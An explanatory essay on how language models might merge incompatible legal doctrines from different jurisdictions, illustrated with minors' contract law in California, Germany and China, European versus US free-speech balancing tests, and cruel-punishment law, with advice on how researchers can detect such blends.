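# Do Language Models Trained on Many Countries' Law Merge Incompatible Legal Doctrines?

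## What it means for a model to blend legal doctrines

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on huge collections of text, including statutes, judgments, textbooks and legal blogs from many countries. Courts in these countries often answer the same question with rules that cannot both apply to one case. Doctrinal blending is the error of combining parts of several such rules into one. For example, a user might ask how an American court would review a state law that stops a religious group from preaching in public parks, and a model might output that the court "must find a compelling interest, subject to the state's margin of appreciation".

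The sentence reads well, and a lawyer would recognise both halves of it. "Compelling interest" belongs to strict scrutiny, the most demanding review US courts apply to restrictions on constitutional rights. The "margin of appreciation" is the latitude that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg gives states when it reviews their decisions. American judges cannot grant this margin, because it governs how an international court treats national authorities and the United States does not belong to the European system. Strasbourg judges do not apply the sentence's rule either, since their usual test does not require a compelling interest. The two halves also conflict, because strict scrutiny requires the government to prove its case, while the margin calls for the reviewing court to hold back. The word "state" changes meaning partway through, from a US state such as Texas to a country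 such as France. A judge trying to follow this rule would not know whom to defer to or how much.

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" to mean either a court's power to hear a case or a legal system with its own sources and courts. Blending concerns the second sense, in which Germany, California and the European Convention system are all jurisdictions. A doctrine is the rule or test that a jurisdiction's courts apply to a type of question. LegalBench is a collection of legal tests for language models, and its *Task organization* describes "rule-recall" tasks, which require a model to state the correct rule on an issue in a given jurisdiction, such as the rule for hearsay in US federal court. The task has to name the jurisdiction because the correct rule depends on it.

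Courts also rank their sources. Authority is binding when a court must follow it, and persuasive when the court may consider it but can reject it. A US Supreme Court decision on the federal Constitution binds every court in California, while a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights is at most persuasive there. Some legal systems go further and require their courts to consider foreign or international law. A rule that courts develop in this way does not count as blended, even if it draws on several legal systems.

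A language model acquires whatever law it has in two stages. In the first, pre-training, it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the words that actually came next more probable. Nobody enters legal rules individually or sorts them by country. In the second stage, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and then on human preferences. People mark the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce answers that the second one scores highly. A rater without legal training could easily prefer the confident sentence about compelling interests and margins to a correct one that reads less smoothly.

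Doctrinal blending means stating or applying a single rule that combines elements from different jurisdictions when the governing jurisdiction's law does not combine them. The definition includes applying a rule because a model can state strict scrutiny correctly and then defer to the government for reasons that only a judge of the European Court of Human Rights would give. An answer that describes the American and European tests separately, naming each, is not blending because it does not combine them into one rule.

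### One purchase under three laws

Errors about religious liberty law are hard to classify, so a simpler example helps. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. Whether the contract holds depends on the country.

In California a minor can make a contract as an adult can, but has the power to disaffirm, or undo, it (Family Code section 6700, in FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code*, 2025). Section 6710, also on FindLaw, lets the minor do so before reaching majority or within a reasonable time afterwards. It does not give the parents that power, so the membership stands until the teenager undoes it. One exception is that a minor cannot make a contract about land at all (section 6701, also on FindLaw). Another covers necessaries. Under Public.law's *Family Code section 6712*, a minor cannot disaffirm a contract to pay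 the reasonable value of things needed for support if the seller actually furnished them and the minor was not in the care of a parent or guardian able to provide them. An online membership would rarely count as a necessary.

German law starts from the opposite rule. Under sections 107 and 108 of the Civil Code, in a translation provided by the Federal Ministry of Justice, a minor of seven or over needs the consent of a legal representative, normally a parent, for any contract that brings more than a legal benefit. Without that consent, the contract takes effect only if the representative later approves it. The seller can demand a decision, and if the representative doesn't answer within two weeks, approval counts as refused. Section 110 makes an exception for pocket money, so the contract is valid from the outset if the minor pays with money the parents gave for that purpose or for free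 use. European Consumer Centre Germany's *Contracts with minors* includes a sample letter for parents who face almost exactly this bill, an internet subscription that costs far more than the child's pocket money. In the letter, the parent argues that the child could not conclude such a contract without a guardian's consent.

The Chinese rule is similar to the German one but not identical. Article 145 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) makes a minor's purchase valid if it suits the minor's age and intelligence. Any other purchase needs the legal representative's consent or ratification (approval after the purchase), unless it purely benefits the minor. If the seller asks for ratification, the representative has 30 days from the notice to give it, and silence again counts as refusal. Article 18 could change the result for this buyer, because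 it treats a 16-year-old who lives mainly on his or her own earnings as an adult.

With some exceptions, a minor's contract in California is binding until the minor cancels it, while in Germany or China it becomes binding only if a parent approves it.

### Blending and the errors that resemble it

If the buyer lives in Sacramento and the question specifies California law, a blended answer might be: "The contract stands unless the minor cancels it, but once a parent has ratified it the minor can no longer cancel." The first half is California law. The second half gives a parent's ratification the force it has in Germany and China but not under section 6710. No court in the three jurisdictions would apply this combined rule to the case.

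A wrong-jurisdiction answer states a real rule correctly but takes it from a jurisdiction that does not govern the case. Here, it would be a correct statement of German law: "The purchase has no effect unless a parent approves it, and if the seller demands a decision the parent has two weeks." *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper on whether cited authority really supports each legal claim, lists this mistake as "cross-jurisdiction transfer" and recommends that a system ground its answer in local authority or narrow the claim. A user who got the German answer could find the rule in a code and notice that the code was German, but could not check a blended rule this way because no code contains it.

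A binding error can be seen only when more than one jurisdiction is considered. For example, a model asked about California and Germany together describes both rules accurately but assigns parental approval to California and the minor's right to cancel to Germany. Yang and colleagues call this weakness a "binding gap": the model can identify plausible conclusions but fail to attach each to its own legal system. Calling a wrong-jurisdiction answer a binding error makes a claim about what the model has learned, not just about its output. A model that gives the German answer to a single question about California may never have learned Californian law, or it may have learned it but attached it to the wrong jurisdiction. Further questions would be needed to tell which.

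Fabricating authority is different from blending doctrines. A model might, for example, cite a nonexistent "California Teen Subscriptions Act" that gives parents 30 days to object. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025) distinguishes inventing a provision from citing a real but irrelevant one, such as citing the section about necessaries in an answer about a gaming membership. A blended answer need not contain either error. The one above could cite section 6710 for its first half and the Chinese Article 145 for its second, and both provisions exist.

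Checking that the sources cited in a legal answer exist will not reveal a blended rule. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) gives attributing a legal standard to the wrong authority as an example of a small deviation that can materially alter a legal analysis. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* distinguishes whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim. In its small worked analysis of 42 pairs of claims and authorities, no output named a fabricated source, so checking only for existence would have found nothing wrong.

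To illustrate an outdated rule, the question has to be asked about Chinese law. Article 58 of China's 1986 civil law, reproduced in China Daily's *General Principles of the Civil Law of the People's Republic of China* (2016), declared null and void any act that a minor of limited capacity could not lawfully perform alone. The Civil Code repealed that law from 1 January 2021, so a model that answers "the purchase is void from the beginning, whatever the parents say" is giving the old Chinese rule. Limited capacity also began at age ten in China Daily's text of the old law, but begins at eight in the Code. An answer that mixed the two texts would combine one jurisdiction's law from two dates, so it falls outside the definition of blending.

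Last comes the vague answer: "Contracts with minors are sometimes unenforceable, so check the local rules." This is true in Sacramento, Berlin and Shanghai and settles nothing in any of them. It names no rule, so it contains no merged rule, and a grader who is hunting for blends should resist finding one. (A model that asks where the buyer lives before it commits itself is doing something else, and something more useful.)

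These categories will be harder to separate in practice. Suppose a model, asked about German law, gives the parent 30 days to answer the seller instead of two weeks. The error matters if the parent approves on day 20, which is too late in Germany. The model may have combined the German rule with the Chinese time limit, or it may simply have got the number wrong, since 30 days is a common period in law everywhere. To call the answer blended with any confidence, a researcher would want evidence that the model's wrong numbers match foreign rules more often than not.

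### One merged answer, or different answers on different days

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can draw different answers. If a researcher asks a model the Californian question 100 times, 50 answers might give the minor a right to cancel and the other 50 might require a parent's approval. The second 50 apply the wrong jurisdiction's rule, but none of the 100 is blended, because each states one country's rule intact. A second model might give 50 answers that combine the right to cancel and the approval requirement into one rule, and 50 vague answers that contain neither. Counting how often each element appears would give 50 and 50 for both models. To tell the models apart, the researcher has to sample many answers to one fixed wording and grade each answer as a whole, checking whether it combines both elements into one rule for the same case.

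Repeated sampling is not enough to detect a merged doctrine. *Place Matters* (2025), which compares how often models invent facts about the law of different places, reports that sampling a model more times can produce signals of hallucinated legal facts. A model that alternates between countries' rules should produce such signals, because its answers contradict one another. But a model that has settled on a merged rule might repeat it consistently, which would look like knowledge of the law.

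An answer that switches between doctrinal positions within a single analysis is a borderline case. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a classification of errors by legal AI systems, includes such answers, for instance one that calls the same contract "not yet formed" in one place and "void" in another. The answer contradicts itself, because a contract not yet formed may still come into being and a void one cannot, but it may not involve any foreign law. It becomes blending if the positions come from different jurisdictions and the model then decides the case by a rule made from both.

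A researcher also cannot rely on outcomes alone. For example, there could be two versions of the purchase, both for a membership that costs far more than the teenager's pocket money. In the first, the seller has sent a bill and nobody has responded. In the second, a parent has approved the purchase and the 16-year-old wants to get out of it.

| Rule applied | Bill sent, nobody has responded | Parent has approved, minor wants out |
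|---|---|---|
| California | Contract stands | Minor can cancel |
| Germany | Contract has no effect yet | Minor is bound |
| Blended rule | Contract stands | Minor is bound |

Every outcome of the blended rule is also the outcome of some real law, and in the first version it is the right one for California. The blend can be detected only by comparing the two versions. Even then, a model that applied Californian law to the first version and German law to the second would give the same pair of results. The researcher therefore has to get the model to state its rule, or to decide both versions in one answer, and to do so repeatedly. Kuzma, in *Jurisdiction-Sensitive Legal AI*, describes scoring by the answer alone as a many-to-one projection, in which different legal arguments lead to the same conclusion, so the conclusion cannot show which argument produced it.

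### What a merged rule does to a human right

A blended answer costs the teenager a membership fee. Developers can also use legal texts to teach a system what human rights require, and there a merged rule can change the kind of norm the system learns.

An absolute right is one that no public interest can justify infringing, such as the right not to be tortured. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and lists no exceptions, and Article 15 does not let states suspend the ban even in wartime. A qualified right is one that the state may restrict if it meets a stated test of justification. For example, the state may limit freedom of expression under Article 10 by law where this is necessary in a democratic society for aims such as public safety or the protection of other people's reputations. Courts do argue about what an absolute right covers, such as how badly officials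 must treat a prisoner before the treatment counts as degrading. But once a court finds that conduct falls within the ban, it does not weigh that conduct against competing interests.

Blending can make a right weaker or stronger than it is in law. Many countries' criminal law has a necessity defence, which excuses a person who broke the law to prevent a greater or imminent harm. A model that combined this defence with the international ban on torture would apply a balancing test, treating torture as lawful if enough lives were at stake. A model could also take the rule in the UN Convention against Torture that "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture and apply it to European freedom of expression. It would then treat every law against incitement to violence, and every order protecting a child witness's name, as a violation.

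Ordinary test questions would probably not reveal the first of these errors. A system with the merged rule, if asked whether the police may beat a suspect to solve a burglary, would weigh the interests and answer no. A system that had learned the ban as absolute would also answer no. Their answers differ only when the interest weighed against the ban is very large, as when a prisoner knows where a bomb is, so a test must include such cases to distinguish the two systems.

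## Balancing rights: the European margin of appreciation and US tiers of scrutiny

Articles 8 to 11 of the European Convention protect private and family life, religion, expression, and assembly and association. These are qualified rights, unlike the absolute ban on torture in Article 3. The first paragraph of each article states the right, and the second sets the conditions under which a state may restrict it. When someone complains to the European Court of Human Rights that a state has violated one of these rights, the judges check those conditions in a fixed order.

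*Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976) is the standard example. Richard Handyside published an English translation of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for readers aged about twelve to eighteen, with a frank section on sex. In 1971 the police seized his stock, and the English courts convicted him under the obscenity statutes, fined him and ordered the books destroyed. He complained under Article 10.

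### The European test, step by step

The judges first ask whether there was an interference, meaning an act of a public authority that limits the right. Convictions, seizures and permit refusals all count. The British government did not deny that it had interfered with Handyside's expression.

The interference must also be "prescribed by law", meaning that it has a basis in national law that is accessible and clear enough for people to foresee the consequences of breaking it. The obscenity statutes met this condition, but a police officer who confiscated books without legal authority would fail it, however good the reasons. In *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions*, Habernal, Faber and colleagues (2023) labelled about 15,000 passages in 373 Strasbourg judgments on Articles 3, 7 and 8 by type of argument, with legal basis as a separate type, and by who was making the argument. The speaker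 matters because judgments include governments' requests for latitude as well as the Court's rulings, and governments often ask for more than the Court grants.

Next, the restriction must pursue a legitimate aim, meaning one the article lists. Article 10's list includes national security, the prevention of disorder or crime, the protection of health or morals, and the protection of the reputation or rights of others. The lists differ slightly from article to article, and Article 9, on religion, leaves out national security. Governments rarely lose at this step, and the United Kingdom satisfied it by relying on the protection of morals.

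Most cases depend on whether the restriction was "necessary in a democratic society". In *Affaire Féret c. Belgique* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights restated the usual test, under which the interference must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim, and the national authorities must have given relevant and sufficient reasons for it. This is the Convention's version of proportionality, a kind of test that courts in many other countries also use. In *Handyside*, the judges said that "necessary" is a lower standard than "indispensable" but a higher one than "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable".

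### The margin of appreciation

In *Handyside*, the British government wanted the Strasbourg Court to check only that the English courts had acted reasonably, in good faith and within the latitude the Convention left them. A minority of the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, wanted the Court to read the Schoolbook itself and judge it directly against the Convention.

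The Court took a position in between. National authorities first assess whether a pressing social need exists, because they are in closer contact with their own society and because European countries had no common view of what morals required. The Court then reviews their decision and makes the final ruling. The latitude this leaves the state is called the margin of appreciation. The Commission had used the idea since 1956 in cases about emergency powers, but lawyers cite the *Handyside* judgment for it.

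The Court found no breach of Article 10, by thirteen votes to one. Handyside had pointed out that the book circulated freely in most member states, and the judges answered that other countries' tolerance did not make the English decision wrong. They added that Article 10 never requires a state to restrict expression. Denmark could therefore allow the book and England ban it without either breaching the Convention. The judgment sets no European rule that such books are obscene, and a model that cited it as authority for such a rule would misstate it.

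Foster's *Fifty years after Handyside* describes the margin in that case as wide. The margin widens when European states lack agreement, when a case raises questions of morals or national security, and when it involves choices of economic and social policy. It narrows when the restriction affects an intimate part of private life or when most member states have settled on the same answer. It also narrows for political speech, which Article 10 leaves little room to restrict, but widens again if the speech calls for violence. These factors have no fixed weights and can conflict, as when a politician attacks a minority during an election.

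Protocol 15, in force since August 2021, added the margin of appreciation to the Convention's text for the first time. Under a new sentence in the preamble, states have the primary responsibility for securing the rights and enjoy a margin of appreciation in doing so, subject to the Court's supervision. The protocol did not change the wording of Articles 8 to 11.

The margin exists because international judges are at a distance from the country under review, so it does not automatically carry over to national judges reviewing their own government. In the House of Lords, then the highest British court, Lord Hope said in *Kebilene* (1999) that national courts cannot use the margin of appreciation when they consider Convention rights at home. English judges may still defer to Parliament on matters such as economic policy, but they do so under English law's division of roles between judges and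 legislators. A model would therefore be wrong to output that an English court "will allow the government a wide margin of appreciation", even though the United Kingdom belongs to the Convention system. This blend is harder to notice than the American one because the Convention does bear on the case.

### The American tiers

American judges do not put every restriction through one test. They first choose a tier of scrutiny, and the choice often decides the case.

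| Tier | Common triggers | Who bears the burden | Interest required | Fit required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Law targets protected speech for its content, or classifies people by race | Government | Compelling | Narrowly tailored; for speech, the least restrictive means |
| Intermediate | Law burdens speech only incidentally, or classifies people by sex | Government | Important | For speech, no substantially greater burden than necessary; for sex, a substantial relation to the interest |
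| Rational basis | Most other laws, such as ordinary economic regulation | Challenger | Legitimate | Any conceivable rational connection |

Under rational basis review, a law stands if a judge can imagine a reasonable ground for it, whether or not the legislature had it in mind.

Three courts each applied a different tier of scrutiny to a 2023 Texas law. The law requires commercial websites to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day. The trial court treated it as a content-based restriction on adults' speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked it, partly because Texas could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The court of appeals treated it as a regulation of what minors may obtain, applied rational basis review and lifted the block. The U.S. Supreme Court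 then applied intermediate scrutiny in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) and upheld the law by six votes to three.

The majority reasoned that adults have a right to see this material but no right to avoid proving their age, so the burden on them was incidental. It also worried that strict scrutiny would cast doubt on age checks in ordinary shops, which nobody seriously challenges. The justices refused to protect those checks by applying strict scrutiny more gently, because in their view the test works only if it is "fatal in fact absent truly extraordinary circumstances". In Strasbourg, by contrast, one formula can be demanding or lenient depending on the width of the margin. An American court that wants a more lenient review is supposed to move to a lower tier, though a sceptic might say that choosing the tier with its consequences in mind is itself a way of balancing.

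*Paxton* also changed which answer is current. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the Court applied a less stringent test than it had in 2004 to a federal law about sexual material online. The majority distinguished the earlier law as a ban on speech between adults. A model trained mostly on older texts might well answer that online age checks face strict scrutiny, an error that would come from outdated American law rather than foreign law.

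A grader could easily mistake a correct description of *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) for a blend of American and European doctrine. The case concerned a federal ban on knowingly giving material support to foreign terrorist organisations, and the U.S. Supreme Court deferred to the executive's view of the facts on national security. In *Paxton*, the Court counted *Holder* as the only time it had held that a law triggered strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and satisfied it. An answer that reports strict scrutiny with deference is therefore correct about *Holder*, though it would be wrong about almost any other speech case.

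*Handyside* and *Paxton* both let the authorities restrict children's access to sexual material, but the agreement is probably superficial. The Texas law in *Paxton* covers only material that lacks serious value for minors, and the Strasbourg judges in *Handyside* accepted that most of the Schoolbook's information was correct and often useful. An American court would probably treat the book as protected speech even for teenagers, apply strict scrutiny to a ban and strike it down.

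The choice of tier also matters in religious cases. Under *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), a neutral, generally applicable law does not trigger strict scrutiny just because it burdens someone's religion, so litigants often dispute whether a law meets that description. The Free Speech Center's *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program* (2026) reports on the 4 November 2026 argument in a free-exercise case in which the Trump administration supported the Archdiocese of Denver. The Court normally decides its cases by the following summer, so any reference answer on free exercise should include a date.

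### Where the tiers do not decide the case

Some speech falls outside the First Amendment's protection. The list in *Paxton* includes obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct. A ban on such speech generally has to pass only rational basis review, so the dispute is about whether the speech belongs in the category. Each category has its own definition, and judges do not treat a strong government interest as a reason to widen it.

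*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) defines incitement. Clarence Brandenburg, a leader of the Ku Klux Klan, told a filmed rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing the white race. Ohio convicted him under a statute against advocating violence as a means of political reform, and the Supreme Court reversed. It held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speaker intends it to produce imminent lawless action and it is likely to do so. A speaker who argues in general terms that violence will one day be justified is protected.

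American law used to protect speech much less. Early in the twentieth century, judges applied a "bad tendency" test, which let the government punish speech that tended to cause harm, however remote. *Bad Tendencies in the ECtHR's Hate Speech Jurisprudence* explains that later tests required a closer connection between the words and the danger, and separate proof of intent.

Gun laws are outside the tiers for another reason. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down New York's rule that people who wanted to carry a handgun in public had to show a special need. Lower courts had been reviewing such laws under strict or intermediate scrutiny, and the majority told them to stop. If the text of the Second Amendment covers what the person wants to do, the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of firearm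 regulation. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Court explained that a modern law must match the principles behind the old ones but does not have to be identical to any of them.

A model that applies a proportionality test to a US gun law is using the wrong test, but the source of the mistake would be hard to establish. It could have come from European Court of Human Rights case law or from an American dissent. Justice Breyer proposed a test very like proportionality for gun laws in his dissent in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), and the majority rejected it.

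### One set of leaflets under both systems

Daniel Féret chaired the Front National party in Belgium and sat in the country's House of Representatives. Between 1999 and 2001 the party distributed leaflets and posters that drew a series of complaints. One leaflet claimed that a refugee centre was poisoning the lives of its neighbours. A poster showed a veiled woman and a man in a turban under the words "couscous clan", and a later version linked them to the attacks of September 2001. The party's programme called for sending immigrants home and giving Belgians and other Europeans priority in social assistance.

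The Brussels Court of Appeal convicted Féret in 2006 under a 1981 statute against racism and xenophobia. It sentenced him to 250 hours of work helping immigrants to integrate, with ten months in prison if he did not do it, and barred him from standing for election for ten years. The court found that the documents incited discrimination, segregation and hatred, but not violence as such.

The European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction by four votes to three. It found that the conviction interfered with Féret's freedom of expression, but that the 1981 statute prescribed the interference, which pursued the legitimate aims of protecting public order and the rights of others. On necessity, the majority held that incitement to hatred need not call for violence or any other crime. Insulting, ridiculing or defaming parts of the population can be enough. The majority also counted the election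 context against Féret, because racist slogans do more harm when a party addresses them to the whole electorate. It thought the length of the ten-year bar might pose a problem, but accepted it.

Voorhoof (2009), in *European Court of Human Rights*, calls the judgment "highly controversial", and Judge Sajó set out the objections in a dissent that two colleagues joined. He argued that the leaflets mostly put proposals to the government and asked for votes, and did not tell readers to boycott immigrants or refuse to serve them. In his view, the state should have had to prove a compelling need and show that it had used the least restrictive measures, and a potential effect on people's attitudes was not enough.

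Suppose an American state copied the Belgian statute and convicted a candidate for the same leaflets. The prosecutor would have to show that the leaflets belong to an unprotected category of speech, most obviously incitement. That argument would fail under *Brandenburg*. Even if unlawful discrimination counts as lawless action, the leaflets were not directed to producing it imminently, and nothing suggests that they were likely to. They are therefore protected political speech. Because the statute punishes them for their content, strict scrutiny applies, and a court would almost certainly overturn the conviction.

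The prosecutor might cite *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), in which the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a man's conviction for organising the distribution of racist leaflets in Chicago. The Court has never formally overruled the case, but later decisions have undermined it so thoroughly that few American lawyers would expect it to save the statute.

### Two blended answers

Asked about the American case, a model might produce this:

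> "Under *Brandenburg*, a state may punish incitement. Incitement does not require a call to violence. Leaflets that stir up hatred of immigrants during an election campaign are enough, so the conviction stands."

The case name and the category are American, and the definition of incitement is the majority's in *Féret*. That definition removes the requirements of imminence and likelihood, and it turns a conviction that should fall into one that stands. The same model, asked about the Belgian case, might produce this:

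> "Belgium may restrict political speech only where there is a pressing social need. Such a need exists only if the speech is likely to produce imminent lawless action. The leaflets did not call for such action, so Belgium violated Article 10."

Here the first sentence is a fair, if incomplete, statement of Convention law. The second comes from *Brandenburg*, and it reverses the judgment.

Either answer is easy to overinterpret. *Bad Tendencies in the ECtHR's Hate Speech Jurisprudence* argues that *Féret* and *Le Pen v. France* (2010) revived in Strasbourg the test that American courts had abandoned. If that is right, a model that upholds the American conviction may be applying either current European law or American law from a century ago. The wording of its answer gives some indication of which. An answer about ridiculing or defaming groups points to *Féret*, while one about the "tendency"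 of the words points to the older American cases.

The Belgian answer has a similar problem, because a model could find a violation by mistaking Sajó's dissent for the court's judgment, without drawing on any foreign law. But Sajó did not require imminence, only unlawful action that followed directly from the speech or that the speech genuinely encouraged. Imminence is therefore the better sign that a model drew on *Brandenburg*. The phrase "least restrictive" is a poor sign because it also appears in the dissent.

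Some borrowed elements would not change the result. An answer that required Texas or Ohio to show a "pressing social need" for punishing the leaflets, and then applied *Brandenburg* correctly, would still free the candidate. But it would blend the two doctrines, and that error might change the result in another case.

### Shared words

Much of the vocabulary is common to both systems, which makes these blends read smoothly.

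| Word | Under Articles 8 to 11 | In US constitutional law |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Names the whole final step: pressing social need, proportionality, and relevant and sufficient reasons | Describes fit; intermediate scrutiny forbids burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but does not require the least restrictive means |
| Narrowly tailored | Not part of the standard formula | Under strict scrutiny of speech, goes with the least restrictive means; for neutral rules on the time and place of speech, demands less |
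| Legitimate | The aim must be on the article's list, and necessity remains to be shown | The weakest interest, sufficient by itself only under rational basis review |
| Proportionate | The restriction, including the severity of any penalty, must be in proportion to the aim | Not a general test for restrictions on speech; appears elsewhere, for example in limits on Congress's power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment |

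"Legitimate" is probably the most dangerous of these terms. A European government can easily show a legitimate aim, but it must still justify what it did. An American government under rational basis review needs only a conceivable connection between its law and a legitimate interest. A model that applied the American sense in an Article 10 case could stop once it found a legitimate aim and uphold almost any restriction.

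Translation adds to the overlap. The French text of *Féret* requires a *besoin social impérieux*, which the Court's English judgments usually render as a "pressing social need". Voorhoof's English summary translates it as "a compelling social need". This is a good translation, but "compelling" is also the adjective that marks strict scrutiny in the United States. The judges in *Féret* wrote that interference with an opposition politician's speech calls for the strictest review. Belgium still won the case, although an American reader would expect the state to lose under that standard.

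## Cruel punishment: the US Eighth Amendment and Article 3 of the European Convention

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", and Article 3 of the European Convention forbids torture and "inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment". Neither text lists public interests that could justify a breach, which makes these rules look simpler than the rules on speech. Lawyers call rules under both texts "categorical", but the word means something different in each system.

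In American law, a categorical rule bars one type of punishment for one class of offenders or offences. *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) bars the death penalty for people with an intellectual disability, and *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) bars it for anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime. *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008) bars it for the rape of a child who survives. *Graham v. Florida* (2010) bars life imprisonment without parole for offenders under 18 who did not kill. Each decision leaves the punishment available for other offenders or offences, so the Eighth Amendment still allows Louisiana to execute an adult for murdering a child.

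Article 3 is categorical because no reason can justify treatment that falls within it. It protects a convicted murderer as fully as an innocent bystander. It also covers treatment not intended as punishment, such as an interrogation, or deportation to a country where the person faces torture. The treatment must reach a minimum level of severity to fall within Article 3. A Strasbourg judge therefore asks how severe it was, while an American judge applying a categorical rule asks who the offender is, what he did and which penalty he faces.

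### How American judges decide that a punishment is cruel

In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), the US Supreme Court wrote that the Eighth Amendment draws its meaning from "evolving standards of decency". JURIST's *Hamm v. Smith* (2025) describes the resulting method as a mix of objective and subjective tests. The justices look for a national consensus, mainly by counting state laws and the sentences that courts impose. They then judge for themselves whether the penalty serves a recognised purpose of punishment.

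The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) describes how this worked in *Atkins*. In 1989, only two death-penalty states and the federal government exempted people with intellectual disabilities from execution. By 2002, another sixteen states had done the same and none had moved the other way. The justices gave more weight to this consistent direction than to the total number of states. They then considered retribution and deterrence, reasoning that people with intellectual disabilities deserve less punishment because they are less blameworthy, and that the threat of execution deters them less because they are less able to control themselves and calculate consequences.

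The number of states that allow a punishment does not always determine whether it is constitutional. Most states allowed the sentence at issue in *Graham*, so the majority relied on how rarely judges imposed it. Several states, starting with Florida in 2023, have authorised the death penalty for child rape to challenge *Kennedy*, which forbids it. A model that learned from those statutes alone could misstate American law without any foreign influence.

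The method also resembles the Strasbourg judges' search for agreement among European states. But the US Supreme Court counts US states, and the justices in *Roper* disagreed about whether foreign practice should carry any weight.

### What the Supreme Court decided in 2025 and 2026

*Atkins* left states to define intellectual disability, and later cases have mostly been about that definition. Florida used to treat anyone with an IQ score above 70 as eligible for execution. The Court struck down this rule in *Hall v. Florida* (2014) because IQ tests have a margin of error, so someone who scores 71 could have a true IQ below 70.

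Joseph Clifton Smith, on death row in Alabama for a 1997 murder, scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests. Alabama's definition of intellectual disability requires an IQ of 70 or below. Justice Sotomayor's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) lists several methods that Alabama suggested for combining the scores, including the median, the average and the highest score alone, which would give Smith 74, 74.6 and 78. But the margin of error around his lowest score extends down to 69. The trial judge thought the scores left a close case, considered evidence about Smith's schooling and daily life, and found that he was intellectually disabled.

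The Supreme Court heard argument in December 2025 on how courts should treat multiple IQ scores, but dismissed the case on 21 May 2026 without deciding the question. Associated Press' *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama’s bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* (2026) reports that Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett joined the three liberal justices in the majority. Justice Sotomayor explained that all the parties agreed the Eighth Amendment does not prescribe a single formula. In dissent, Justice Alito called it "flagrantly unsound" to rely on the lower end of the lowest score, and Justice Thomas wanted to overrule *Atkins*.

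The dismissal leaves the lower courts' rulings in place, so Alabama still cannot execute Smith, but the Court created no new rule about IQ scores. A month later the Court refused to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner. Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case*, notes that experts for both the defence and the state had found him ineligible for execution. The refusal makes his execution likely, but the Court did not rule that the Eighth Amendment permits it. A model could easily infer a nonexistent holding from headlines about either case.

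### Different tests inside the prison

American courts use the "evolving standards" method to decide which sentences a state may impose. They apply other tests to the treatment of prisoners, which depend heavily on what officials knew or intended.

*Farmer v. Brennan* (1994) governs Eighth Amendment claims about prison conditions. Dee Farmer, a transgender woman in a federal men's prison, said that another inmate had beaten and raped her after officials placed her in the general population. The Court held that a prisoner must show both a substantial risk of serious harm and deliberate indifference, meaning that an official knew of the risk and disregarded it. If the risk was obvious, a court may infer that the official knew about it, but an official who didn't know has not violated the Eighth Amendment.

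The leading case on force against prisoners is *Hudson v. McMillian* (1992). Guards in Louisiana had punched and kicked Keith Hudson while he was in handcuffs and shackles, loosening his teeth and cracking his dental plate. The Court asked whether the guards had used force in a good-faith effort to maintain discipline, or "maliciously and sadistically" to cause harm. Hudson did not have to prove a serious injury. In *Goldey v. Fields* (2025), the Court refused to let a federal prisoner sue individual officers for damages over excessive force, but it did not change the *Hudson* test.

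A prisoner who challenges an execution method has to propose another one. Russell Bucklew argued that Missouri's lethal injection would cause him extreme pain because of tumours in his throat, and suggested nitrogen gas. In *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019), the Court required him to show that a feasible and readily available alternative would significantly reduce a substantial risk of severe pain, and that the state had refused it without a legitimate reason. He lost by five votes to four, partly because no state had yet used nitrogen. Alabama has since adopted it. Anthony Boyd, whom Alabama planned to execute with nitrogen, proposed a firing squad instead. In October 2025 the Court declined to stop his execution, with three justices dissenting.

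Intention matters less under Article 3 than under the Eighth Amendment. The European Court of Human Rights treats an intention to humiliate as an aggravating factor, but it can find conditions in a prison cell degrading even if nobody intended them to be. An answer from a language model that required European prisoners to prove deliberate indifference would add an American condition to Article 3, and prisoners in overcrowded cells could lose cases they should win.

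### Who the Eighth Amendment protects

A school principal in Miami struck James Ingraham, a 14-year-old student, more than twenty times with a wooden paddle. Ingraham needed medical treatment and missed several days of school. In *Ingraham v. Wright* (1977), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Eighth Amendment did not apply, however severe the beating, because it protects people convicted of crimes.

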